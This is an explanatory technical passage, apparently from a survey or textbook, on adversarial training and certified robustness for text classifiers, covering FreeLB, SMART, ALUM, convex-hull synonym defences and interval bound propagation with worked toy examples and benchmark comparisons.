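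The difference could also arise because random noise makes training less steady, since each draw pushes the model in a different direction. Miyato and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At every update, they averaged the gradients from nine random perturbations, which made the random method's gradient at least as steady as VAT's at the start of training. They also gave the random method's loss the best weight they could find. The random method still did worse than VAT with a single perturbation and the default weight. They concluded that most of VAT's advantage comes from taking the maximum over directions instead of the average.

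In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) repeat the geometric argument to support one-step embedding noise for methods that adapt a pretrained model by training only a small share of its parameters. Their step changes every coordinate by the same amount, $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, in the direction that raises the loss. On a small sample of Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank, the noise raised clean accuracy by 23.6 percentage points with LoRA, which trains low-rank corrections to the weight matrices. When they trained all the parameters, the gain was 1.3 points.

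Cohen and colleagues suggest that having few trainable parameters makes the adversarial signal more focused. Alternatively, LoRA alone may have been far below its attainable accuracy on so few examples, which left more room for any help to improve it. The smaller figure is closer to the gains Miyato and colleagues measured.

In one experiment from the same work, worst-case noise had no advantage over random noise. Models were trained on 1,000 clean word pairs to recognise how two words are related, then tested on words with a letter missing. Accuracy was 60.7% with no noise in training, 60.8% with adversarial noise and 61.2% with random noise, differences well within the variation between runs. A missing letter often makes the tokenizer split the word into different fragments, which moves its embedding far outside the small region covered by the noise, so choosing the worst direction within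 that region doesn't help.

### "Good" and "bad" move apart

Adversarial training changes the embeddings as well as the layers above them. Language-model pretraining places antonyms such as "good" and "bad" close together. In the baseline classifier, "bad" was still the third-nearest neighbour of "good" after training on IMDB, at a cosine distance of 0.361. With random noise it was the sixth-nearest, at 0.377. Adversarial training moved it to 19th, at 0.463, and VAT moved it to 21st, at 0.464. "Good" also dropped from fourth to 36th among the neighbours of "bad".

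This happens because the model can lower its loss by moving apart words with opposite meanings that sit close together. A small shift covers most of the distance between such words, and the worst-case search will find it. In the two-input example, the gradient pushes $s$ along $w$ with a strength proportional to one minus the probability of the correct label. That factor is 0.182 for the clean input and 0.406 for the perturbed input, so the perturbed input pushes the embedding towards its own class more than twice as hard.

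Mrkšić and colleagues needed lists of antonyms to separate words this way by counter-fitting. Here the sentiment labels were enough, but they separate words only as far as the task requires. Words of similar sentiment drew closer. The cosine distances from "great" to its 15 nearest neighbours ranged from 0.244 to 0.399 without adversarial noise and from 0.159 to 0.331 with it. The much weaker "good" dropped from third to 15th on that list. These are only three words from one data set, chosen because sentiment depends on them, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not show that the embeddings improved in general.

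### A regulariser, "no longer intended as a defense"

Goodfellow and others had presented adversarial training in image recognition as both a regulariser and a defence against malicious inputs. Miyato and colleagues presented it only as a regulariser for text, because an attacker who submits words can't supply perturbed embeddings.

This shows that the training examples are not themselves attacks. A smoother classifier might still withstand attacks made of real words, but the experiments did not test any. The size of the noise gives some reason to doubt that it would. After adversarial training, the nearest neighbour of "great" is at a cosine distance of 0.159. If both embeddings have the typical length of 16, replacing one word with the other moves the embedding by about 9. The noise radius that worked well on IMDB was 5 for the entire review, so this single swap would already exceed it.

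## Why does FreeLB train on every step of the search?

FreeLB searches for worst-case noise in several short steps and trains the model on the noisy embeddings from each step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard multi-step search, trains the model only on the final embeddings. Both methods run the whole network forwards and backwards at every step, and a backward pass that reaches the embeddings can also compute the parameter gradients with little extra work. FreeLB updates the model with the average of these gradients across all the steps, while PGD doesn't use the ones computed along the way.

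Zhu and colleagues developed FreeLB for fine-tuning, in which a model that has learned from a large amount of unlabeled text is then trained on labeled examples of one task. They mainly used BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, and RoBERTa, which has a similar design but learned from about ten times as much text.

### What a longer search costs

The single step of Miyato and colleagues follows the gradient at the starting point, which may not be the best direction further out. PGD takes $K$ shorter steps and recomputes the gradient before each one:

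$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert_F \le \epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t)\rVert_F}\right), \qquad g(\delta_t) = \nabla_\delta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t), y\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step length, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the length of the whole perturbation, treated as a single vector. The projection $\Pi$ shrinks the perturbation to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer. Zhu and colleagues skip the embedding normalisation used in Miyato's method. They perturb only the word embeddings, not the vectors that encode each word's position.

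The search needs $K$ forward and $K$ backward passes. PGD then needs one more of each at the final point to compute the parameter gradient, so Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that it takes roughly $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training. In their CIFAR-10 image experiments, a seven-step search raised the training time from 780 minutes to 5,418.

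### FreeAT and YOPO

Shafahi and colleagues' method, FreeAT, uses both gradients from each backward pass immediately, changing the perturbation to raise the loss and the parameters to lower it. It repeats this $m$ times on the same batch and divides the number of passes through the data set by $m$, so the total computation stays close to that of ordinary training. With $m = 8$, training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes. The network classified 46.8% of images correctly under a 20-step attack, compared with 45.8% after seven-step PGD training. Accuracy on clean images was 86.0%, down from 95.0% with ordinary training.

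Zhu and colleagues object that FreeAT uses stale gradients. At step $t$, it computes the gradients for the parameters and the perturbation at their old values, $\theta_{t-1}$ and $\delta_{t-1}$, and then updates both. Each is therefore updated against the old value of the other, and the mismatch grows with the step size.

YOPO (*You Only Propagate Once*; Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by holding the parameters fixed during the search. A perturbation of the input affects the network only through the first layer, so YOPO runs one full forward and backward pass, freezes the gradient at the first layer's output, and updates the perturbation $n$ times using only the first layer. After $m$ such rounds it sums the parameter gradients and updates the parameters once. On small images it matched PGD's robustness in a fifth to a quarter of the time.

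If the first layer is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, so all $n$ of YOPO's first-layer steps point in the same direction and amount to one step $n$ times as long. Zhu and colleagues removed the extra steps, which makes FreeLB close to YOPO with $n = 1$. Zhang and colleagues had already described FreeAT as essentially that algorithm with earlier parameter updates. FreeLB's contribution was to bring an existing idea, collecting parameter gradients during the search and applying them together, to embeddings and large language models, and to make it work with dropout.

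### The algorithm

For each batch, FreeLB does the following:

1. Draw every coordinate of $\delta_0$ at random between $-\epsilon/\sqrt{N}$ and $\epsilon/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of coordinates. Set the total gradient $g_0$ to zero.
2. Run the network forwards and backwards at $X + \delta_{t-1}$, starting with $t = 1$.
3. Add $1/K$ of the parameter gradient to the total: $g_t = g_{t-1} + \frac{1}{K}\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(X+\delta_{t-1}), y)$, averaged over the batch.
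4. Use the embedding gradient from the same pass to take one PGD step, from $\delta_{t-1}$ to $\delta_t$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $t = K$, then update the parameters once: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau g_K$, where $\tau$ is the learning rate.

The two-input classifier from the previous section shows which points enter training. It has $w = (2, -1)$, and its input $(1, 0.5)$ is labeled "positive". Let $\epsilon = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $K = 3$, and let the random start be $(0.1, 0.2)$. This start is perpendicular to $w$, and a random direction in a real text model is very nearly perpendicular too.

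| Perturbation | Length | Probability of "positive" | Loss | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta_0 = (0.100, 0.200)$ | 0.224 | 0.818 | 0.201 | FreeLB |
| $\delta_1 = (-0.079, 0.289)$ | 0.300 | 0.741 | 0.299 | FreeLB |
| $\delta_2 = (-0.258, 0.379)$ | 0.458 | 0.647 | 0.436 | FreeLB |
| $\delta_3 = (-0.341, 0.366)$ | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.492 | PGD |

The projection cut the third step's perturbation from length 0.640 to 0.5. FreeLB computes $\delta_3$ but never trains on it, because the loop ends first. With $K = 2$, which Zhu and colleagues chose for the four largest GLUE tasks, the model trains on one random perturbation and one that follows a single gradient step. FreeLB never includes the unaltered embeddings in its loss, whereas Miyato's method always does.

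FreeLB's average loss in the example is 0.312, below PGD's 0.492. With the same step size and number of steps, FreeLB therefore trains on milder noise, so comparing the two methods tests the effect of milder noise as well as the reuse of gradients. The radius $\epsilon$ may matter little. On RTE, one of the smallest GLUE tasks, the settings were $\epsilon = 0.15$, $\alpha = 0.03$ and $K = 3$. A random start typically has length $\epsilon/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.087, and two steps add at most 0.06, so the points used in training practically never reach the edge of the ball.

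### A larger batch at PGD's price

The parameters stay fixed during the search, so the average of the $K$ gradients is the gradient of the average loss:

$$g_K = \nabla_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(Z,y)\in B}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)\right]$$

This is the gradient for a batch with $K$ versions of every text, each with the original label. A batch of 32 texts with $K = 3$ acts like a batch of 96, which explains the name "Free Large-Batch". The passes run one after another, so the processor does not have to hold the larger batch in memory. But the three versions of a text lie close together along one path, so the model learns less from them than it would from three different texts.

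FreeLB is "free" relative to PGD, since it gets its extra training points from passes that PGD would make anyway. It still needs $K$ times as many passes as ordinary fine-tuning. FreeAT compensates by going through the data fewer times, but FreeLB does not, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a significant overhead in their conclusion.

In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) timed both methods with a smaller RoBERTa on three tasks. FreeLB took 2.2 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary training, and PGD took 4.1 to 10.2 times as long. Both methods used five search steps by default, so the number of passes alone would predict a much narrower gap. Some of the difference probably comes from the implementations.

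### One dropout mask for the whole search

Fine-tuning RoBERTa normally includes dropout, which uses a random mask to choose which units stay on in a forward pass. If every pass draws a new mask, each step of the search attacks a different network. The model then trains on $\delta_1$ with a different network from the one used to compute it, and $\delta_1$ may not be the worst direction for the new network. FreeAT has the same kind of mismatch because its parameters change after the gradient is computed.

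FreeLB draws one dropout mask for each batch and keeps it for all $K$ passes. The next batch gets a new mask, so dropout still regularises the model over the course of training. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect on three tasks. In RTE, the model judges whether one text follows from another; in CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatical; and in MRPC, whether two sentences from the news mean the same. RTE and MRPC scores are percentages of correct answers. CoLA scores are Matthews correlations times 100, so guessing scores about 0 and perfect predictions score 100.

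The table shows medians over five runs of RoBERTa-large on the development sets, with standard deviations in brackets where available. The PGD and FreeAT scores are rounded.

| Fine-tuning method | RTE | CoLA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.61 (1.67) | 67.57 (1.30) | 90.69 (0.54) |
| FreeAT | 86.7 | 68.8 | 90.7 |
| PGD | 87.4 | 69.7 | 90.9 |
| YOPO, two first-layer steps per pass | 87.05 (1.36) | 70.40 (0.91) | 90.44 (0.62) |
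| FreeLB, new mask at every step | 87.14 (1.29) | 69.31 (1.16) | 90.93 (0.66) |
| FreeLB, one mask | 88.13 (1.21) | 71.12 (0.90) | 91.42 (0.72) |

Keeping the dropout mask fixed adds 1.0 point on RTE, 1.8 on CoLA and 0.5 on MRPC. FreeLB beats PGD by 0.7, 1.4 and 0.5 points on the same tasks, so training on every step helps at most about as much as keeping the mask fixed.

### How large are the gains?

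RTE's development set has 277 examples, so FreeLB's gain of 2.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning is seven more correct answers. FreeLB gets two more right than PGD. On MRPC's 408 development examples, it gets three more right than ordinary fine-tuning.

The scores also vary with the random seed, which determines the order of the data and the initial weights of the output layer. If we treat the medians as means, the spread between seeds gives the RTE gain a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the gain is about 2.7 standard errors. The gain is 5.0 standard errors for CoLA and 1.8 for MRPC, so the CoLA result is the most convincing of the three and the MRPC result is uncertain. These standard errors account only for variation between seeds. With 277 evaluation examples, the choice of examples gives any single RTE accuracy a standard error of about two points, although comparing models on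 the same examples is somewhat more precise.

Tasks with more training data have steadier scores and smaller gains. On MNLI, which has 393,000 training pairs and is the same kind of task as RTE, accuracy rose from 90.2% to 90.6%. On SST-2, which involves classifying the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, it rose from 96.56% to 96.79%. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned ALBERT, a model that reuses the same parameters across its layers. FreeLB improved its scores on every task, with gains of 0.1 points on MNLI and 1.7 on CoLA.

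The FreeLB paper reports results for the best combination of radius, step size and number of steps on each task, so its development scores probably overstate the method's benefit. The GLUE test sets, whose labels are hidden, provide a better check. On them, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and its RTE score from 66.4 to 70.1, though its MRPC scores fell slightly. An ensemble of seven RoBERTa models fine-tuned with FreeLB for each task scored 88.8 overall, compared with 88.5 for the baseline, which was also an ensemble. RoBERTa's gain on CoLA shrank from 3.6 points on the development set to 0.2 on the test set, and its gain on RTE from 2.5 to 0.5. Combining several models already evens out unlucky runs, which may leave less for FreeLB to correct.

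Gains on other benchmarks were also modest. On ARC, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, FreeLB raised RoBERTa's test accuracy from 84.13% to 84.81% on the easy set and from 64.44% to 65.36% on the challenging set. Zhu and colleagues reached 85.44% and 67.75% after training on additional question sets, the best single-model results at the time, but most of the improvement on the challenging set came with the extra data. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, a single FreeLB model scored 72.2% on the test set, against 72.1% for the published RoBERTa.

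### Is a flatter loss the reason?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to invariance: after FreeLB, the loss changes less when the embeddings move. They measured the largest increase in loss near each development example,

$$\Delta L_{\max}(X, \epsilon) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta), y\big) - L\big(f_\theta(X), y\big)$$

with a search of 2,000 PGD steps. In a preliminary check, searches from 100 random starts ended at almost the same value, which suggests that they found the true maximum. The comparison included only the examples that all models classified correctly, 227 of them for RTE. For each example, Zhu and colleagues reduced the radius until a reference model withstood the attack. Because this favours the reference model, they did it twice, with a FreeLB model and a PGD model as the reference.

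With the FreeLB reference, the median increase on RTE was $5.1 \times 10^{-4}$ for ordinary fine-tuning, $4.7 \times 10^{-4}$ for PGD and $3.0 \times 10^{-4}$ for FreeLB. FreeLB also had the smallest median on CoLA and MRPC, and with the other reference. The increases varied widely between examples, with standard deviations on RTE of about 1.5, 1.0 and 0.16 respectively. All three models were nearly flat for the typical example, but a few examples had increases thousands of times larger, and these may matter more for accuracy.

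A flatter loss also does not always come with a higher score. On MRPC, the ordinary model had the largest median increase of the three but also the highest accuracy, 91.67% against 91.17% for the other two. On CoLA, PGD's median increase was 21 times that of ordinary fine-tuning, yet its model scored higher, 70.84 against 69.91. FreeLB seems to flatten the loss around most texts, but these results do not establish that flatness causes the better scores.

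The theoretical argument is even weaker. Zhu and colleagues cite a theorem that a learner whose output does not change under $T$ transformations can have a generalisation error up to $\sqrt{T}$ times smaller. They reason that FreeLB trains for invariance to as many as $K$ perturbations of different sizes, while PGD trains for invariance to one. With $K = 3$, the error could shrink by a factor of up to 1.73. On RTE it fell from 14.4% to 11.9%, a factor of 1.2. This is consistent with the theorem, but no improvement would be too, since the theorem only limits how large the gain can be. FreeLB also does not make the output exactly invariant, and three points along one short path are hardly three independent transformations.

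### SMART and ALUM penalise changes in the output

The next methods returned to the kind of penalty that Miyato's VAT uses. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left[ L\big(f_\theta(X_i), y_i\big) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell_s\big(f_\theta(X_i + \delta),\, f_\theta(X_i)\big) \right]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty and $\ell_s$ is the KL divergence in both directions added together. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ limits each coordinate separately. SMART takes only one search step. It also adds a proximal term, which penalises the model if its outputs on clean text move far from those of a running average of its earlier parameters. This keeps fine-tuning from changing the pretrained model too abruptly.

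With RoBERTa-large, SMART scored 92.0% on the RTE development set, compared with FreeLB's 88.1%, and 91.1% on MNLI, compared with 90.6%. Jiang and colleagues claim a lead over FreeLB on six of eight tasks. The MRPC comparison is faulty because it sets FreeLB's accuracy of 91.4% against SMART's F1 score of 92.1. SMART's accuracy was 89.2%. Its RTE result also looks less impressive on the test set, where a single SMART model scored 87.9% and the ordinary RoBERTa ensemble scored 88.2%.

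Removing one part of SMART at a time shows how much the noise contributes. BERT-base scored 63.5% on RTE with ordinary fine-tuning and 71.2% with SMART. Without the adversarial penalty it still scored 70.8%, a difference of one example, and without the proximal term it stayed at 71.2%. Either part alone was almost enough, which suggests that on a small task the benefit comes from steadier fine-tuning, with or without noise. The penalty did matter on MNLI, which is better evidence because its development set is much larger. Accuracy there was 84.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 85.6% with SMART, but 84.8% without the penalty and 85.4% without the proximal term.

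In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) moved the noise into pretraining. Their method, ALUM, drops the proximal term and keeps the VAT penalty with a single search step. A label-free target suits this stage because the hidden word may be only one of several that fit the gap equally well. ALUM begins with ordinary pretraining and adds the penalty later.

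Its best experiment controls for computing time. Liu and colleagues pretrained one BERT for a million steps, using ALUM in the second half, and another for 1.6 million ordinary steps, which took about as long. After the same ordinary fine-tuning, the ALUM model scored 85.8% on MNLI and the ordinary model 85.0%. On SQuAD 2.0, a test of finding answers in a passage, the ALUM model's F1 score was 80.2, compared with 77.8 for the ordinary model. The extra computing time therefore does not explain ALUM's gain.

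The gains were smaller for RoBERTa-large, which had already trained on far more text. Further pretraining with ALUM raised MNLI accuracy from 90.2% to 90.9%, whereas further ordinary pretraining raised it to 90.3%. RTE rose from 86.6% to 87.3%, a gain of about two examples, and CoLA rose from 67.8 to 68.2. Liu and colleagues also combined the two stages by fine-tuning the ALUM model with SMART, which raised its test accuracy on SNLI from 93.0% to 93.4%.

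### Random noise and newer encoders

A method that needs less computation raises doubt about whether any search is necessary. In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2020) replaced SMART's worst-case noise with random noise. Their method, R3F, needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and they report that it matches or exceeds FreeLB and SMART on many tasks. This conflicts with the text experiments of Miyato and colleagues, in which adversarial noise always beat random noise. Those experiments used LSTM classifiers and added the random noise to an ordinary classification loss. R3F instead penalises changes in the output, so the penalty may supply most of the benefit in fine-tuning. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) cites R3F's better results as the reason to leave FreeLB and SMART out of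 its comparisons, so it does not independently confirm those results.

Wang and Lin's benchmark includes two newer models. DeBERTa-v3 is a successor to BERT and RoBERTa, and BGE-M3 turns texts into vectors for search. The table shows how many percentage points clean accuracy changes when FreeLB replaces ordinary fine-tuning. MR is another set of film-review sentences, and SciTail tests whether a model can tell if a scientific statement follows from a text.

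| Model | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | +0.44 | +0.75 | +1.05 | +0.80 | +0.76 |
| RoBERTa-base | +1.32 | +0.47 | +0.58 | +0.19 | +0.64 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.00 | +0.47 | −1.51 | +0.14 | −0.23 |
| BGE-M3 | +0.49 | +1.12 | −0.29 | +0.24 | +0.39 |

FreeLB still helps the two older models, by less than a point on average. It does not help DeBERTa-v3 overall, mainly because of one poor result on MRPC, and the gain for BGE-M3 is small. Wang and Lin used the same noise settings for every task, so tuning might improve these numbers. They also reported no spread between seeds, so individual differences could be chance. Even so, their results support training on every step rather than only the last, since FreeLB had higher clean accuracy than PGD in 13 of the 16 comparisons.

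Researchers still use FreeLB in 2026, often as a baseline. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) compares against it, using three steps and the original range of radii. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a competition entry on separating an argument's logic from its content, combined FreeLB with other training losses and got a ranking score of 57.53. A version that used a KL penalty instead of FreeLB got the same score. When the team moved to a larger model, they kept the KL penalty and dropped FreeLB because of the compute it needs.

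## Which region should stand for a word and its synonyms?

Miyato's method and FreeLB compute their noise without using the positions of other words in the embedding space. A defence against synonym replacement needs those positions, and Dong and colleagues propose three criteria for the region it should search. The region should contain the embedding of every allowed substitute. It should contain as little else as possible, because training on unnecessary points makes it harder for the model to learn anything useful. Gradient steps should also be able to search the region well, so it should be continuous and convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

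Dong and colleagues compare three candidates: a norm ball around the original word, the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the word and its synonyms, and the convex hull of the word and its synonyms. They call the hull the theoretical optimum because it is, by definition, the smallest convex set that contains all the substitutes.

### Pointing the noise towards existing words

Before anyone trained on hulls, Sato and colleagues kept Miyato's norm limit but built the noise out of directions that lead to real words. Let $x_i$ be the embedding at position $i$ and $v_k$ the embedding of a nearby word $k$. The perturbation at that position is

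$$r_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, d_{ik}, \qquad d_{ik} = \frac{v_k - x_i}{\lVert v_k - x_i \rVert_2}$$

so $d_{ik}$ is an arrow of length 1 from the current word towards word $k$, and the weight $\alpha_{ik}$ sets how far to go. The algorithm looks for the weights that raise the loss most, subject to $\lVert\alpha\rVert_2 \le \epsilon$ for the whole text. As in Miyato's method, one linear step gives the answer:

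$$\alpha_{ik} = \epsilon\,\frac{h_{ik}}{\lVert h \rVert_2}, \qquad h_{ik} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ik}} = d_{ik}\cdot g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the same embedding gradient as in HotFlip. HotFlip uses the full distance to the new word and makes one swap, while this method mixes all the directions. To save computation, the sum covers only the ten nearest words, which the algorithm recomputes at every training step.

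The perturbed embedding can still land far from any word. A negative weight moves it away from word $k$, and because every arrow has length 1, a positive weight can carry it past a close neighbour. The limit $\epsilon$ applies to the weights rather than the perturbation, so if all ten arrows at a position pointed the same way, the perturbation could be $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as long as $\epsilon$.

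The restriction did little harm to clean accuracy and sometimes improved it. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the error rate fell by 0.04 percentage points on IMDB, 0.36 on Elec and 1.60 on Rotten Tomatoes, but rose by 0.07 on DBpedia. Sato and colleagues used $\epsilon = 15$ for their method and 5 for Miyato's, so the two kinds of noise were not equally large. A variant that moved each word along its single best direction had an error rate of 6.64% on IMDB, compared with 6.08% for the full method, so the benefit probably doesn't come from imitating individual replacements.

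The main aim of directing the noise towards nearby words was to make it readable. In one positive review, the strongest direction at "better" led to "worse". This is easy to interpret, but it shows that a word's ten nearest neighbours can include words that are not synonyms. Training then keeps the label "positive" while moving "better" towards a word that should change the label. To avoid this, a defence needs a list of permitted substitutes.

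### Ball, box and hull around one word

We can compare the three regions using the two-input classifier from the earlier sections, with $w = (2, -1)$. Suppose its input $(1, 0.5)$ is the embedding of "great", and an attacker may replace "great" with "fine" at $(0.6, 0.4)$ or "superb" at $(0.9, 1.1)$. The scores are 1.5, 0.8 and 0.7, so the classifier classifies all three words as positive, and the attacker's best choice is "superb", which has the lowest score.

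| Region | Contains all three words? | Area | Lowest score | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | Yes | 0.125 | 0.70 | $(0.9, 1.1)$, "superb" |
| Box | Yes | 0.28 | 0.10 | $(0.6, 1.1)$, no word |
| Ball of radius 0.5 | No, misses "superb" | 0.79 | 0.38 | $(0.55, 0.72)$, no word |
| Ball of radius 0.61 | Yes | 1.16 | 0.14 | $(0.46, 0.77)$, no word |

The hull is the triangle between the three words. The box lets each coordinate vary separately, so it includes a point with the first coordinate of "fine" and the second of "superb", which scores much lower than any real word. The ball has to reach the most distant synonym, so it extends that far in every direction.

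Sato's noise moves the word outside every region except the balls. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, it moves "great" 96% of the way to "fine" and adds half of the step from "great" to "superb", ending at $(0.57, 0.71)$ with a score of 0.43. These two fractions add up to more than 1, which a weighted average doesn't allow.

The differences are greater in a real embedding space. The hull of a word and its eight synonyms has nine corners, so it extends in at most eight directions. The box around it extends along nearly all of the 256 or 300 coordinates, and the ball extends in every direction. In Miyato's method and FreeLB, a single ball covers the whole text. If an attacker could replace every word of a 239-word review with a synonym 0.61 away, a ball containing the new text would need a radius of $0.61\sqrt{239}$, or 9.4. The search could then move a single word by that entire distance, which is fifteen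 times as far as its synonym.

### Is noise stronger than an attack on words?

The toy numbers help test the claim by Zhu and colleagues that their embedding adversary is "strictly stronger" than a text-based one. An adversary given more options can always do at least as much damage, so the claim holds whenever the ball contains every allowed substitute. It can also hold when the ball leaves some out. For example, the ball of radius 0.5 excludes "superb" but contains a point that scores 0.38, lower than the 0.70 for "superb".

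But this depends on the radius and on the classifier. With a radius below 0.36, the noise can't bring the score down to 0.70, so the word swap lowers the score more. The same happens with noise of length 0.5 if $w$ keeps its length but points from "superb" straight towards "great". Replacing "great" with "superb" then lowers the score by 1.36, while the noise lowers it by only 1.12. If the decision boundary is curved, we can conclude even less, because a low loss everywhere inside the ball doesn't rule out a high loss just outside it.

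The claim therefore doesn't hold in general, and a radius small enough to preserve the meaning may be too small to reach the synonyms.

### The worst point in the hull is at least as bad as the worst word

Let $S_i$ be the set of embeddings of the words allowed at position $i$. An attacker chooses from $\mathcal{W} = S_1 \times \dots \times S_n$, the set of all combinations of allowed words. A search over hulls chooses from $\mathcal{H} = \mathrm{conv}\,S_1 \times \dots \times \mathrm{conv}\,S_n$. Each word is a weighted average of its synonym set, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on the others. Therefore $\mathcal{W}$ is a subset of $\mathcal{H}$, and

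$$\max_{U \in \mathcal{H}} L\big(f_\theta(U), y\big) \;\ge\; \max_{U \in \mathcal{W}} L\big(f_\theta(U), y\big)$$

If no point in the hulls fools the model, no permitted combination of synonyms does either.

For a linear score the two sides are equal. Write the score as $b + \sum_i a_i \cdot u_i$, where $u_i = \sum_j \lambda_{ij} v_{ij}$ is a weighted average of the words $v_{ij}$ at position $i$. Then

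$$a_i \cdot u_i = \sum_j \lambda_{ij}\,(a_i \cdot v_{ij}) \;\ge\; \min_j\, a_i \cdot v_{ij}$$

because a weighted average can't be lower than the smallest number in it. The lowest score at each position therefore belongs to a real word, and since the loss of a two-class model rises as the score of the correct class falls, so does the highest loss. Halfway between "fine" and "superb", for example, the toy classifier's score is 0.75, between their scores of 0.8 and 0.7.

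A deep network can do worse between words than at any of them. Let $t$ run from 0 at one synonym to 1 at another, and let ReLU be the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Two such units are enough to produce the score

$$1 - 3\left[\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(t - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

This equals 1 at both words and $-0.5$ halfway between them. The network classifies both synonyms correctly, so an attacker can't cause an error by swapping them. A search over the hull would still find the midpoint, and the network would be trained on it. This training may help by smoothing the function near real words, but it uses some of the network's capacity to correct errors that no text can cause. For this reason, Dong and colleagues added a term to ASCC that favours points near words.

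### The assumption that every point keeps the meaning

Training on a convex hull of synonyms gives every point in the hull the label of the original text. At the corners, which are the synonyms themselves, this label is only as reliable as the synonym list. The points in between don't correspond to any text, so their label is an assumption that nobody can check by reading.

The assumption can fail when an unrelated word lies inside the hull or close to it. If "awful" had the embedding $(0.83, 0.67)$, near the middle of the toy triangle, training would teach the model to call it positive. This is more likely when the embeddings put synonyms far apart. The assumption can also fail because two words may be interchangeable in one sentence but not in another.

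Errors also build up when substitutes have substitutes of their own. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, tried grouping all words connected by chains of counter-fitted neighbours. Of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, 19,122 ended up in a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore define each synonym set relative to the original word and don't let an attacker replace a substitute with another substitute of its own.

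Merging synonyms is the simplest defence, since it shrinks the region to one point and makes swapping one synonym for another harmless, but it lowers accuracy. On IMDB, Dong and colleagues found that a model with merged synonyms had 71.3% accuracy both with and without an attack. ASCC reached 82.5% on clean reviews and 79.0% under the Genetic attack.

### Proving robustness over the box

The box contains a lot of useless space, but it makes a proof quick to compute. Interval bound propagation (IBP), a method first developed for images, computes a range for every number inside the network that holds for all inputs in the box. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other class, no combination of synonyms can change the prediction. Jia and colleagues needed this because their IMDB reviews have a median of $10^{31}$ permitted versions, far too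 many to try.

The calculation starts with the lowest value $\ell_j$ and the highest value $u_j$ of each coordinate $j$ across the synonym set. For a linear layer $z = a \cdot s + b$, the output is lowest when the positive weights meet the low ends of their ranges and the negative weights meet the high ends. It is convenient to write the range as a centre and a radius:

$$\mu = a \cdot \frac{\ell + u}{2} + b, \qquad r = |a| \cdot \frac{u - \ell}{2}, \qquad z \in [\mu - r,\ \mu + r]$$

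where $|a|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. In the toy example the first coordinate runs from 0.6 to 1.0 and the second from 0.4 to 1.1. The centre of the score is $2 \cdot 0.8 - 0.75 = 0.85$ and its radius is $2 \cdot 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.75$, so the score lies between 0.10 and 1.60. It stays positive, which proves that neither synonym changes the prediction.

If an activation function never decreases, as with ReLU, applying it to both ends of the input range gives the output range. Jia and colleagues derived the corresponding rules for multiplication and softmax, which LSTMs and attention layers use.

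A failed proof doesn't mean that an attack exists. If the toy classifier subtracted 0.5 from every score, "great", "fine" and "superb" would score 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2, all still positive. But the lower bound would be $-0.4$, so IBP could not certify the text.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

IBP computes each range separately, without tracking how the numbers depend on one another. Suppose two units in a hidden layer both compute the toy score, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but IBP uses only the range of each unit, 0.10 to 1.60, so it returns a range from $-1.5$ to $1.5$.

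Each further layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. A linear layer with weights $a$ turns input widths into an output width of $|a| \cdot (u - \ell)$, so positive and negative weights can't cancel. If the absolute weights of every unit add up to 3 and the activations don't narrow the ranges, ten layers multiply the width by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that this widening kept IBP from giving a usable certificate for BERT.

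Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, avoid some of the loss at the first layer. They consider attackers who may make at most $\delta$ replacements, and a box around the inputs would also allow replacements everywhere at once. Their input region is a convex hull instead, although Dong and colleagues describe this method as using a box too. For $\delta = 1$, the hull's corners are the original text and every text that differs from it by one replacement. Running each corner through the first linear layer and keeping the lowest and highest results gives exact bounds for that layer, and only the later layers use boxes. For a single-word text, the toy score would run from 0.70 to 1.50 instead of from 0.10 to 1.60.

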